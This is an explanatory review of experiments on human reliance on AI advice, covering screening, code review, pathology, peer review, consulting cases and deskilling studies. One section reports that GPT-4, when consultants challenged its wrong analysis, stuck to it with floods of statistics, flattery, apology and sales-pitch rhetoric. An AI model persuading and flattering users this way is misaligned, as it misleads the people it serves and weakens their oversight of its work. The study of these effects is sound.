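Screeners rejected more applications with the AI's help, and they chose better. The researchers had told GPT-4 to fail any application that did not clearly meet a criterion, and had set its pass mark so that it would reject more than half of all applications, as Solve wanted. Outside judges scored the applications. In every condition, those that screeners passed scored higher than those they rejected, and the gap was wider with AI. For innovativeness, the gap was 0.15 points without AI, 0.37 with the verdict alone and 0.31 with the verdict and reasons. Adding reasons made screeners follow the AI more often but did not improve their choices.

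Experts and community screeners responded similarly except when the AI recommended a pass and gave reasons. In that case, the community screeners' pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points and the experts' by only 3. This is reassuring for firms, because a busy manager will probably see clean reports more often than any other verdict. However, the "experts" were people affiliated with MIT Solve. They knew the programme's standards, but may have known no more than the students about a given medical technology.

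The researchers also recorded mouse clicks for everyone except Solve's staff. They report that screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's objective rejections overrode them more often, especially when they had the AI's reasons. Their figures support the weaker claim that the AI's verdict with reasons swayed heavy clickers less than light clickers. But heavy clickers also tended to reject more of these proposals when they had no AI, and in the group with reasons they still passed slightly fewer than light clickers did. Screeners also chose how much to click. Someone who already doubts a verdict may click around for evidence against it, so the data cannot establish that making people engage more would make them override more.

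### What the written reasons did

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, focuses more on the AI's explanations. It describes an "oversight paradox" in which organisations add explanations to strengthen people's judgment, but the explanations increase people's reliance on the AI. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, particularly when rejecting ideas. Both AI groups still made better decisions than the group without AI, but screeners who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only a verdict. The study also found signs that explanations may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

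The newest version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is more critical. It finds that the AI's verdict alone improved decisions, but the verdict with reasons did not. Reasons made screeners more likely to follow the AI's rejections, including rejections of proposals that an independent expert panel would have let through. All three versions draw on the same experiment, so they are not independent confirmations. They agree that reasons increase compliance but differ on whether screeners given reasons still did better than screeners with no AI.

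Lack of time may explain part of the effect. Screeners took about as long over each decision with AI as without it, so any time they spent on the AI's reasons left less for the proposal. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, an eye-tracking experiment published in 2026, similarly found that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were deciding on. But participants accepted the AI's advice no more often than before and were no more confident in their decisions.

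The evidence of harm from another experiment is now less certain than it first seemed. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes work by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues, in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only a probability of being right. The team revised the paper in August 2026 and now reports that the differences between its four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .055), concluding that no one kind works for every task. A consultancy therefore has good reason to test whether written explanations help its managers, but not yet to remove them.

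### Developers who started from an automated review

In software firms, a colleague usually reads new code and comments on it before release. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers with industry experience to review short programs (75 to 528 lines). The researchers had planted problems in the programs, ranging from clumsy structure to faulty logic. The developers reviewed some programs from scratch and started others from a review by GPT-4. For a third set, they started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this review but told the developers that an AI had produced it.

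Working from scratch, developers typically found half of the planted problems. Starting from GPT-4's review, they also found half, although that review already contained 42% of them on average. Had they searched the rest as well as they did alone, the formula from the earlier sections would give

42% + (58% × 0.5) = 71%

Instead they added about 8 points, or roughly 14% of what GPT-4 had missed. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians, and overlapping errors may account for part of the shortfall.

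The places where developers commented suggest that the AI narrowed their search. Developers commented on 484 different lines of code across all reviews done from scratch, but on 371 across those that started from GPT-4's review, even though they reported more problems per review when starting from the AI's (11.8 on average, against 7.7). A single review covered about as much code either way, but developers who started from the same AI review tended to comment on the same places. This matters when several people review the same work, because a partner who starts from the same AI report as a manager is less likely to notice what the manager overlooked.

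Most of the extra problems GPT-4 raised were minor. Two outside developers rated severity on a three-point scale, giving the planted problems an average of 2.2 and the extra ones 1.6. One bug that GPT-4 missed made a program convert hexadecimal numbers using base 8 instead of base 16. The reviewers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 had raised, so their reviews grew longer without covering more of the serious faults.

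The AI did not save time either. Reviews averaged 42 minutes from scratch, 56 with GPT-4's review and 57 with the complete list. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that AI slows reviewers down. The developers had to check each comment against the code, but a manager who has used the same tool for a year might check less and finish sooner.

The main result is also imprecise, because each condition had only 24 reviews. The best estimate is that GPT-4's review made no difference to the odds of finding a planted problem, but the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double. Tufano and colleagues advise running the automated review only after the manual one, an order that other researchers have tested directly. Developers may not welcome that order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment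 at the company WirelessCar Sweden, they generally preferred getting an AI review upfront to asking for help when they wanted it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

### How far a verdict moves an expert's estimate

Anchoring on an AI's verdict is easier to measure when the same person has also judged the same item without it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Genetic tests need enough tumour cells to be reliable, so the researchers used a threshold of 25% and counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side.

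Bad advice did limited harm. In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, about 7%, it moved an expert from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side. In 29 others, good advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the right side. The experts' average error also fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. The average could improve even though bad switches outnumbered good ones because most improvements did not move an estimate across the threshold.

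The denominator of the 7% figure includes every assessment in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, and bad advice could not spoil a correct answer in those cases. Among experts who were right and then saw a wrong estimate, the share who switched must have been higher than 7%. But people's estimates vary from day to day, and a few of the 38 might have crossed the threshold without any AI. A comparison group that repeated the task unaided would have shown how many.

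Rosbach and colleagues then estimated how much weight the experts gave to each source. Leaving out a constant, the result was

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at roughly 30%, on the other side of the threshold. Giving advice this much weight can be sensible, because the average of two independent and equally accurate estimates is usually better than either. Experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although they moved less, and this is the stronger sign of a problem.

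Time pressure changed the size of the mistakes more than their number. For half of the images, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown. Bad advice overturned a correct answer 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points under time pressure. Across all assessments, the weight the experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. This second result is more reliable because the comparison of errors uses only 38 assessments. A manager with a client call coming up is under a different kind of pressure, but may well rely more on the AI's score for the same reason.

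The AI's opinion is also less independent of the manager's than it might seem, since both have read the same deck. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, Alex Moehring said that people fail to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a November 2026 press release, describes a similar result from an MIT study. Even a very capable AI will not make people more accurate if they don't realise that it is repeating what they already know, and this misunderstanding can make their decisions worse. If the manager and the AI both accept the battery forecast because the arithmetic is correct, their agreement adds little evidence that the forecast is sound.

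Pathology experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident with the AI present relied on it more. Disagreeing with an AI may also lower confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports on an experiment with 440 people in which conflicting advice, presented as coming from an AI, was associated with lower confidence, with a larger drop among those who rejected the advice. A manager who correctly overrides a report may therefore feel less sure than one who wrongly accepts it, and may be less willing to override the next one.

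### What changes when the AI gets better

Some of these results are out of date. The MIT Solve and code review experiments used GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, and the pathology experiment used a small image-recognition network that was highly accurate on only about half of the images. The 42% of planted problems that GPT-4 found, the low severity of its other comments, and the 38 bad switches against 29 good ones all depend on how good those systems were. Current systems can be much better reviewers. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors preferred the AI's reviews of unpublished research papers to those of well-paid experts in the large majority of cases.

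The complete list in the code review experiment gives some idea of how people would use a much better tool. Developers kept nearly everything on it and so reported almost all the planted problems, but they saved no time. Because the list included every planted problem, this condition could not test how well developers would find what a very good tool misses. Suppose a tool caught 90% of problems and developers still found only 14% of the rest. Together they would catch about 91%, far more than developers found with GPT-4 or alone. The developers would add just over one problem in a hundred, compared with five if they searched as well as they did from scratch.

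People may also try less hard when the AI is better. In a field experiment described in the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each and varied the quality of the AI that helped them. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. Those with the worse AI put in more effort, spent longer on the résumés and were less likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. They also got better at working with the AI over time.

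This result does not mean that a firm should buy a worse tool, because Dell'Acqua compared only specific quality levels in systems older than today's models. Under the break-even formula, a sufficiently accurate AI will make up for even a very inattentive recruiter. The result matters most for work in which the AI is good enough that people trust it but still makes mistakes that a careful person would catch. Reviewing the logic of a consulting deck may be that kind of work.

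A firm can't assume that experience keeps senior people from relying too much on the AI, because the findings are mixed. Dell'Acqua's result came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, but the more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, and expertise made little difference at MIT Solve. These studies defined experience differently and used different tasks, so they don't show whether a partner would resist a wrong verdict better than a new manager.

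Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate the people overseeing it. Modern systems fail rarely but unpredictably. If an AI misses a serious error in one deck out of fifty, a manager who reads all fifty closely will usually have nothing to report, and the partner will have trouble telling that manager from one who read only the AI's summary.

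## Experiments on how professionals respond to an AI's comments and arguments

An AI reviewer can comment on a draft and leave the judgment to a person, or it can argue for a conclusion and answer objections in a chat. The experiment on comments produced the result most favourable to AI-first review. When an AI supplied the answer, people often accepted wrong answers they would have avoided alone. The AI was available throughout these experiments, so they cannot measure deskilling either.

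### Comments on experts' own reviews

The largest experiment was at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. About four experts review each paper, and authors at such conferences increasingly complain that reviews are short and vague. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built an AI system that read each review alongside the paper and gave the reviewer suggestions for improving the review (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025).

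The system posted its comments privately about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It made five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Two calls drafted comments separately, a third merged them, a fourth removed errors and nitpicking, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Automated tests then blocked comments that only restated the review or offered nothing constructive. Reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the comments.

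This order protected the reviewers' independent judgment, because they had read and scored the paper and written down their objections before the AI commented. The AI did not receive their scores, and Thakkar and colleagues did not design it to suggest new criticisms. It was the first to check the review, but it gave no verdict on the paper that could anchor the reviewer's judgment.

The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive comments, but only 18,946 did, mainly because the system rated most of the others good enough already. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect because the first figure leaves out reviews that needed no improvement, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

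Most reviewers changed nothing. Using an AI to compare the versions, the researchers counted 17.7% of the nearly 70,000 comments as adopted. Reviewers were far from accepting comments automatically, but they may not have weighed them carefully either. Those who submitted close to the deadline revised less often, so many may have run out of time.

The revised reviews were clearer, at least among reviewers who took the advice. Thakkar and colleagues chose 100 reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the comments. Two AI researchers compared the revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Across all the reviews selected for comments, revision added an average of only 14 more words than in the control group. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the researchers had selected their reviewer for comments, which suggests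 that they had more to respond to. The papers' acceptance rate did not change significantly. These results don't measure whether reviewers became better at spotting a flawed paper.

In two of the published examples, the review became more specific after the AI's comments, but only the first reviewer had to work out a better argument. That reviewer had objected that several theorems relied on a strong assumption. When the AI asked why that was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier works that had gone beyond the assumption. The second reviewer had complained that a paper covered too few visual tasks. The AI suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word.

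Thakkar and colleagues followed the reviews through to the conference's decisions. They did not report how the same reviewers wrote later reviews without the system, so the experiment can't show whether the comments taught the reviewers anything or made them dependent on being prompted.

A consultancy could copy this arrangement. A manager who wrote "forecast not convincing" on the battery deck would get a comment prompting them to explain the problem, and might then name the subsidy. But a manager who had missed the subsidy would get no help, because the system responds only to what the reviewer has already written. The firm would not save any reading time either.

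### Consultants who accepted a wrong analysis

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who ran the recruiter experiment, and several colleagues tested what happens when consultants have an AI's analysis available while they are still forming their own. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the study, which a journal formally published in March 2026. The 758 participants worked at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large strategy consultancy. They first did a task without AI, which measured their starting level. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

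About half of the consultants developed a new product and a plan for selling it, a task that suited GPT-4. Those who had the model completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. People who scored in the lower half on the first task improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. These figures measure work done with GPT-4 open, and finding out whether consultants keep any skill they pick up from an AI would take a different kind of experiment.

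The other half got a case the researchers had designed so that the model would fail. The consultants had to advise a fictitious clothing company on which of its brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to use both sources to reach the right answer. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews.

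| Condition | Consultants who chose the right brand |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60% |

If GPT-4 never turned a wrong answer into a right one, it misled about one in six of the consultants who would have solved the case alone (13.9 / 84.5), and about three in ten among those also given the overview (24.5 / 84.5). If it did correct some wrong answers, it must have misled even more consultants. The overview clearly did not protect consultants from the model's mistake. It may have made them more willing to rely on GPT-4, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

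The scores are dated, and a current model might well connect the interviews with the spreadsheet. The consultants' acceptance of GPT-4's wrong answers still matters, because they were experienced professionals doing familiar work with a financial incentive to do it well. They all had the interview notes, and most of their colleagues solved the case without AI. Harvard Business School attributes the failures to overreliance on the AI's output, not to ignorance of the task. The random assignment shows that access to GPT-4 caused the drop in scores, but the explanation is less certain. Some consultants may have trusted GPT-4's reading of the interviews, while others may never have gone back to the notes once they had a plausible answer. A firm would need to respond differently to each form of overreliance.

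Most consultants with GPT-4 still got the answer right, but they were doing the analysis themselves and had the evidence in front of them. A manager reviewing the finished deck sees only the evidence the analyst put on the slides, so is less likely to notice what the AI left out. The subsidy problem in the battery deck is the same type of error.

### What GPT-4 did when consultants objected

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied GPT-4's replies to 72 BCG consultants who tried to check its answers in the clothing case. Walsh's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the researchers logged every exchange, a total of 4,339 prompts, and found that GPT-4 generally defended its first answer more strongly the more the consultants challenged it.

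The number of participants is a little unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants for the study. The 4,339 prompts would average about 18 each for 244 people but 60 each for 72, which is a lot for a case with a one-hour limit. Most likely, the prompts came from the larger group and the 72 were the ones who challenged the model, but neither article explains the difference.

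Walsh describes three stages in how GPT-4 responded to consultants who questioned its recommendations. When a consultant first asked for a justification, GPT-4 produced a flood of statistics and other material that supported its recommendation. When the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful and transparent, but kept the same conclusion. If the questions continued, it used a widening range of arguments until the exchange resembled a sales pitch. The researchers sorted these tactics using Aristotle's three means of persuasion.

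| Type of appeal | Examples from GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|
| Credibility (*ethos*) | Apologising for an error but treating it as minor; displaying its calculations; telling the consultant they had not supplied the data |
| Logic (*logos*) | Comparing precise-looking figures; reframing the analysis to support the same conclusion |
| Emotion (*pathos*) | Telling the consultant they were right; echoing their wording; writing "we", as if the two were partners |

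This coding describes the replies but does not show that they changed anyone's decision. To show that, the researchers would have had to vary the replies at random, for instance by giving half of the doubtful consultants GPT-4's usual defence and the other half a neutral list of evidence for and against, then comparing the final recommendations. Comparing long exchanges with short ones would not show it either, because a consultant who objects five times probably had stronger doubts to begin with than one who objects once. Walsh also does not report how many of the 72 abandoned a correct view.

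Hila Lifshitz, a co-author, nevertheless told Walsh that the whole approach of keeping a human in the loop "is compromised". According to the more cautious summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the flood of unrequested data "could" lead users to override their expert judgment. The study's design supports the cautious claim better. The MIT Solve experiment assigned written reasons at random, so it offers stronger evidence that an AI's arguments change decisions.

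The categories are also very broad. An AI that was right and patiently explained why would compare figures, show its calculations and probably apologise for any confusion. An analyst defending a sound slide would do much the same. In a short commentary on the study, Stephen Downes makes the related point that language models imitate how people respond when asked to validate an answer. He also doubts that the business case had a correct answer at all. That objection is weaker, because 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI chose the same brand, which would be surprising if the choice were just a matter of taste.

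Downes's remaining complaint, that the study examined a model from 2023, is fair. Developers have since changed how their models handle disagreement, so a firm would need to test its own system by challenging it on answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong. The system's replies help a manager judge an answer only if it defends right answers more firmly than wrong ones. A system that gives way on both is as unhelpful as one that defends both equally hard, though it will feel more agreeable.

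For this reason, the researchers' recommendation to check facts outside the chat is sensible even if the persuasion had little effect. In the battery case, a manager who doubts the sales figures will learn more from the country's subsidy rules than from asking the AI whether it is sure. The researchers also suggest "judge agents", AI systems that criticise another AI's output. These might catch more errors, but they would also give the manager another AI's opinion to consider.

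### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how having an AI's answer available affects people's willingness to admit that they can't judge. In a review, the right response to the battery forecast may be "I can't tell whether this market is a fair guide, so find out", and a manager who signs off instead has made a judgment without the knowledge to support it.

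Marcoccia and colleagues recruited 3,132 people online for the five experiments and asked them six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. The researchers chose such questions because relying on an AI that is usually right is sensible, which makes it hard to distinguish good delegation from a loss of independent judgment.

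In the first four experiments, participants saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it. In the fifth, which the researchers call Study 4, it appeared automatically, as an AI's report might arrive attached to a deck. In the last three experiments, some participants also earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

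| Study | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When the advice appeared automatically and participants weren't paid for accuracy, the share fell from 35% to 1%. The results were consistent across the studies, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Study 2 has the lowest figures without AI, perhaps because participants also rated their confidence, which may have encouraged them to guess.

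In the unpaid groups of the last three studies, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and those with AI answered only 9.2%, so the AI replaced at least two thirds of the answers that people would have got right. Average confidence in Study 2 nevertheless rose from about 30 to 76 on a scale of 100. The BCG consultants gave up a much smaller share of their correct answers. The two-thirds figure would be a poor estimate for managers, because the consultants had evidence to check and professional experience to draw on, while people answering the film questions had little beyond memory.

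Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. In Studies 2 and 3, it reduced how often they consulted the AI, in Study 3 from 5.3 to 4.5 of the six questions. With payment, the share of correct answers among people with AI rose from 10% to 17% in Study 2, from 11% to 16% in Study 3 and from 7% to 14% in Study 4. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's readiness to decline, but they found no sign of this, and the effects of payment and AI access were largely independent.

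Even with payment, people with AI answered far too often for their own good. Under the payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it has a better than even chance of being right. In the paid part of Study 4, people with AI were right on 14% of questions, declined 7% and so were wrong on 79%. Over six questions, the rule gives them an average result of

6 × (0.14 − 0.79) × 10 cents = −39 cents

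People without AI answered correctly 27% of the time, declined to answer 39% of the time and answered incorrectly 34% of the time, losing about 4 cents on average. They answered slightly too often as well, but the AI made this habit nearly ten times as expensive.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI changed people's willingness to withhold judgment, not their capacity to do so. The AI's answers were of the same quality whether or not people were paid for accuracy. If access to the AI had removed people's ability to judge, a ten-cent reward could not have restored part of it. The conclusion is persuasive for the improvement that payment produced, but in Study 4 payment closed only about a third of the gap in correct answers between people with and without AI.

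The rest of the gap may have little to do with willingness. People who rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 may have sincerely believed the AI and had no doubt to suppress. They had no obvious way to know that this AI was nearly always wrong, and their experience with other chatbots may have given them good reason to trust it. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from trust, from the lower effort of accepting a ready answer, or from the answer's fluent wording. The cause matters to a firm because rewards for accuracy can make a careless manager check more but do much less for one who is sincerely convinced.

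Managers also have more at stake than ten cents. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their overreliance on automation. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether putting people's reputations at risk would restore more of their willingness to say "I don't know".

These experiments could not test what happens when the AI is usually right, which is the largest uncertainty. Three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered the film questions correctly. With one of these models, many of the people who stopped saying "I don't know" would have answered correctly, so their reduced caution would have been an improvement. But all three models failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in the film *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A manager with a good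 AI reviewer will see such errors only occasionally, after a long run of sound advice, and may be even less inclined to say "I don't know".

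## Experiments that take the AI away

A manager who accepts a wrong AI verdict might still review well without the tool. To test whether using AI weakens people's own judgment, researchers have to let them work with an AI for a while, remove it, and compare them with people who never had it. Several experiments have done this, mostly with short tasks and participants who had little at stake. In most of them, the people who had used AI did somewhat worse afterwards. But in the experiment closest to professional review, patent lawyers had an AI for three months, and the experienced ones then reviewed a draft without it better than colleagues who had never had the tool.

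### What a fair removal test needs

Switching the AI off shows how well people perform on their own, and assigning the AI at random makes its users similar to the comparison group at the start. The groups also have to stay similar until the end, which is easy to get wrong. A weak participant can get through the early tasks with the AI's help, while a similar person working alone fails them and drops out. The comparison group then looks better only because its weakest members have left.

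Losing a helpful tool halfway through is also annoying, and annoyed people may try less hard regardless of what they have learned. A careful experiment therefore takes something away from the comparison group too, such as a page of notes.

People who practise a task alone usually get better at it, so the AI users may fall behind without having lost any skill. Missed practice is the whole problem for a new analyst, but missing a morning of it is trivial for a manager with fifteen years of experience. In the manager's case, the firm would want to know whether the manager is worse than before.

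### Fractions and reading after a few minutes with AI

The largest set of removal experiments is in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans through an online research platform for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading. The AI was GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025. They had given it each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer at once.

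In Experiment 1, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had the AI for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning. The other group worked alone throughout. Participants saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could press a button to skip a problem. The last three problems, which were the same for everyone, served as the test. Because pay did not depend on correct answers and participants were told that wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues interpreted skipping as a decision to give up.

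| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in Experiment 1 is unreliable for a reason that Liu and colleagues point out. They excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could solve enough problems by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone (26%) but only 6 of the 191 who had the AI (3%).

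A worst-case calculation shows how much this could matter. If the AI group had contained the same proportion of people who deserved exclusion, about 44 of them would still have been in the final sample of 185. Suppose none of those 44 solved a single test problem. The other 141 would then have solved

(0.57 × 185) / 141 = 0.75

of the problems, about the same as the group without AI. The true effect is unlikely to be zero, because some of the 44 would have solved something, but Experiment 1 can't establish how large it is.

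Experiment 2 fixed the problem. Its 667 participants first answered three easy fraction questions without help, and Liu and colleagues used those results to decide whom to exclude. This removed similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the comparison group. The comparison group also had a sidebar that showed solutions they had already seen. It disappeared before the test, as the AI did for the other group.

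With these repairs, the gap shrank to 6 points, which is still unlikely to be chance (*p* = .019) but is small. On a three-problem test, it is one fewer solved problem for every five or six people. The AI group also skipped slightly more often, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = .24). Experiment 2 is therefore decent evidence that a few minutes with an AI lowers performance right afterwards, but weak evidence that people in general give up more.

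#### Who lost the most

After Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the AI. The losses were concentrated among people who had asked it for answers.

| How people used the AI | Share of AI group | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers directly | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |
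| *Comparison group, no AI* | – | *77%* | *7%* |

Participants chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that hints are safe or that answers are harmful. The people in the third row ignored the AI, so it taught them nothing, yet they solved 12 points more than the comparison group. They were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start, even though the groups' scores on the easy opening problems were not significantly different. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less interested before they used the AI.

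The randomized comparison still allows a rough estimate of the effect of copying answers. If the AI did no harm to people who asked for hints or ignored it, the whole 6-point loss fell on the 61% who asked for answers. Their average loss would be 6 / 0.61, or about 10 points, slightly less than the 12-point gap between them and the comparison group. If so, a large part of that gap could be a real effect of copying answers. Liu and colleagues could test that assumption by randomly assigning people to an AI that gives only hints.

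#### Reading comprehension

Experiment 3 is a little closer to reviewing a document. 201 people answered questions on short texts from practice materials for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. They did one question alone, then five with or without GPT-5, then three alone. People who had used the AI solved 76% of the final questions, compared with 89% for those who had not, and they skipped more. Liu and colleagues also counted an answer as skipped if it arrived within five seconds, which is too little time to read the text.

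The reading result suggests that the effect is not limited to arithmetic. But it is less precise than the other results, with 168 people in the final sample and only one question to check that they could do the task.

#### Lost skill or less effort

These experiments almost certainly did not measure skill decay, because adults do not forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. The AI group had practised less, since many had copied answers while the others worked through a dozen problems and saw their mistakes corrected. The AI group may also have tried less hard. If they could have solved the extra problems they skipped, skipping would explain about half of the gap in each experiment. Low effort could explain more of the gap if some wrong answers were careless.

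Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why effort might fall. After an AI has finished several problems in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder. People who have not struggled with a problem also never find out what they can manage, so they may give up sooner. Both reasons are plausible for a manager who is used to reading a one-page AI report, but neither has been tested directly. The participants were also in their first few minutes without the AI and had nothing to gain from a right answer. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect would last until the next day, or whether months of use would make it larger or smaller.

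A firm should therefore take these results mainly as a warning about people's willingness to make an effort. Consistent with this, Marcoccia and colleagues found that a small payment for accuracy restored some of the judgment people had surrendered to an AI. Nobody has yet repeated Liu's fraction test with payment for correct answers, which would be an inexpensive way to distinguish a loss of effort from a loss of ability.

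### Learning something new with AI

For juniors, the more serious concern is never-skilling, and several experiments have tested whether people learn a new subject less well with AI. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026) studied 52 software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a set of ready-made code. *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of this research by Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), reports that some of the developers had a GPT-4o chat assistant during a 35-minute task. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged about 50%, compared with about 67% for the others.

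The difference is large but uncertain. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 30 points. Developers who asked the assistant about concepts or for explanations tended to learn more. As in Liu's experiment, they chose to work that way, so curiosity or ability may explain part of their advantage.

The participants were working programmers, so the result is more relevant to a firm than a test of students would be. But the library was new to them. The experiment shows what can happen when professionals use AI on their first day with an unfamiliar subject, and it provides little evidence about skills they already had.

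The same limit applies to the experiment whose participants most resemble a consultancy's managers and analysts. In 2024, Boston Consulting Group had its own consultants use ChatGPT for data science tasks that most of them could not have done well alone, such as writing code. They did much better than colleagues without the tool, but when they later answered questions on the subject without AI, they showed no lasting gain in knowledge.

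This is bad news for a firm that hopes its staff will learn new skills just by using AI. It doesn't show deskilling, because the consultants had no data science skill to lose. The test also didn't measure how well they could judge a market forecast, which is the kind of skill they had spent years acquiring. In the battery case, the result applies more to an analyst who has an AI build the forecast and then has to explain how it works than to the manager who questions the subsidy.

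#### When AI helped people learn

The design of an AI tool can make a large difference to how well people perform once it is taken away. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two kinds of AI on nearly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. Compared with ordinary classroom practice, an open chatbot that would give answers raised practice scores by 48%, and a guided tutor that made students work on the problem raised them by 127%. In the exam that followed, which students took without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% worse than students who had never had AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had never had AI.

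The researchers, not the students, decided who got which tool, so this comparison is much stronger evidence than those involving the hint-seekers in Liu's experiment or the curious developers in Shen and Tamkin's. The guided tutor avoided the harm but did not significantly improve exam scores, despite its very large advantage in practice. A school that chose a tool by its practice scores would therefore have been badly misled.

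Other experiments found that using AI improved people's later performance without it. Riva and colleagues describe one by Contractor and Reyes in which undergraduates used ordinary generative AI to learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. On later tests without AI, they scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than students who had learned without it, and the advantage remained a week later. By then, students who had used the AI to explain ideas had gained more than those who had used it to write. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the American Arbitration Association's interview with the law professor Daniel Schwarcz, describes a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in a legal task did better later, after losing access to it.

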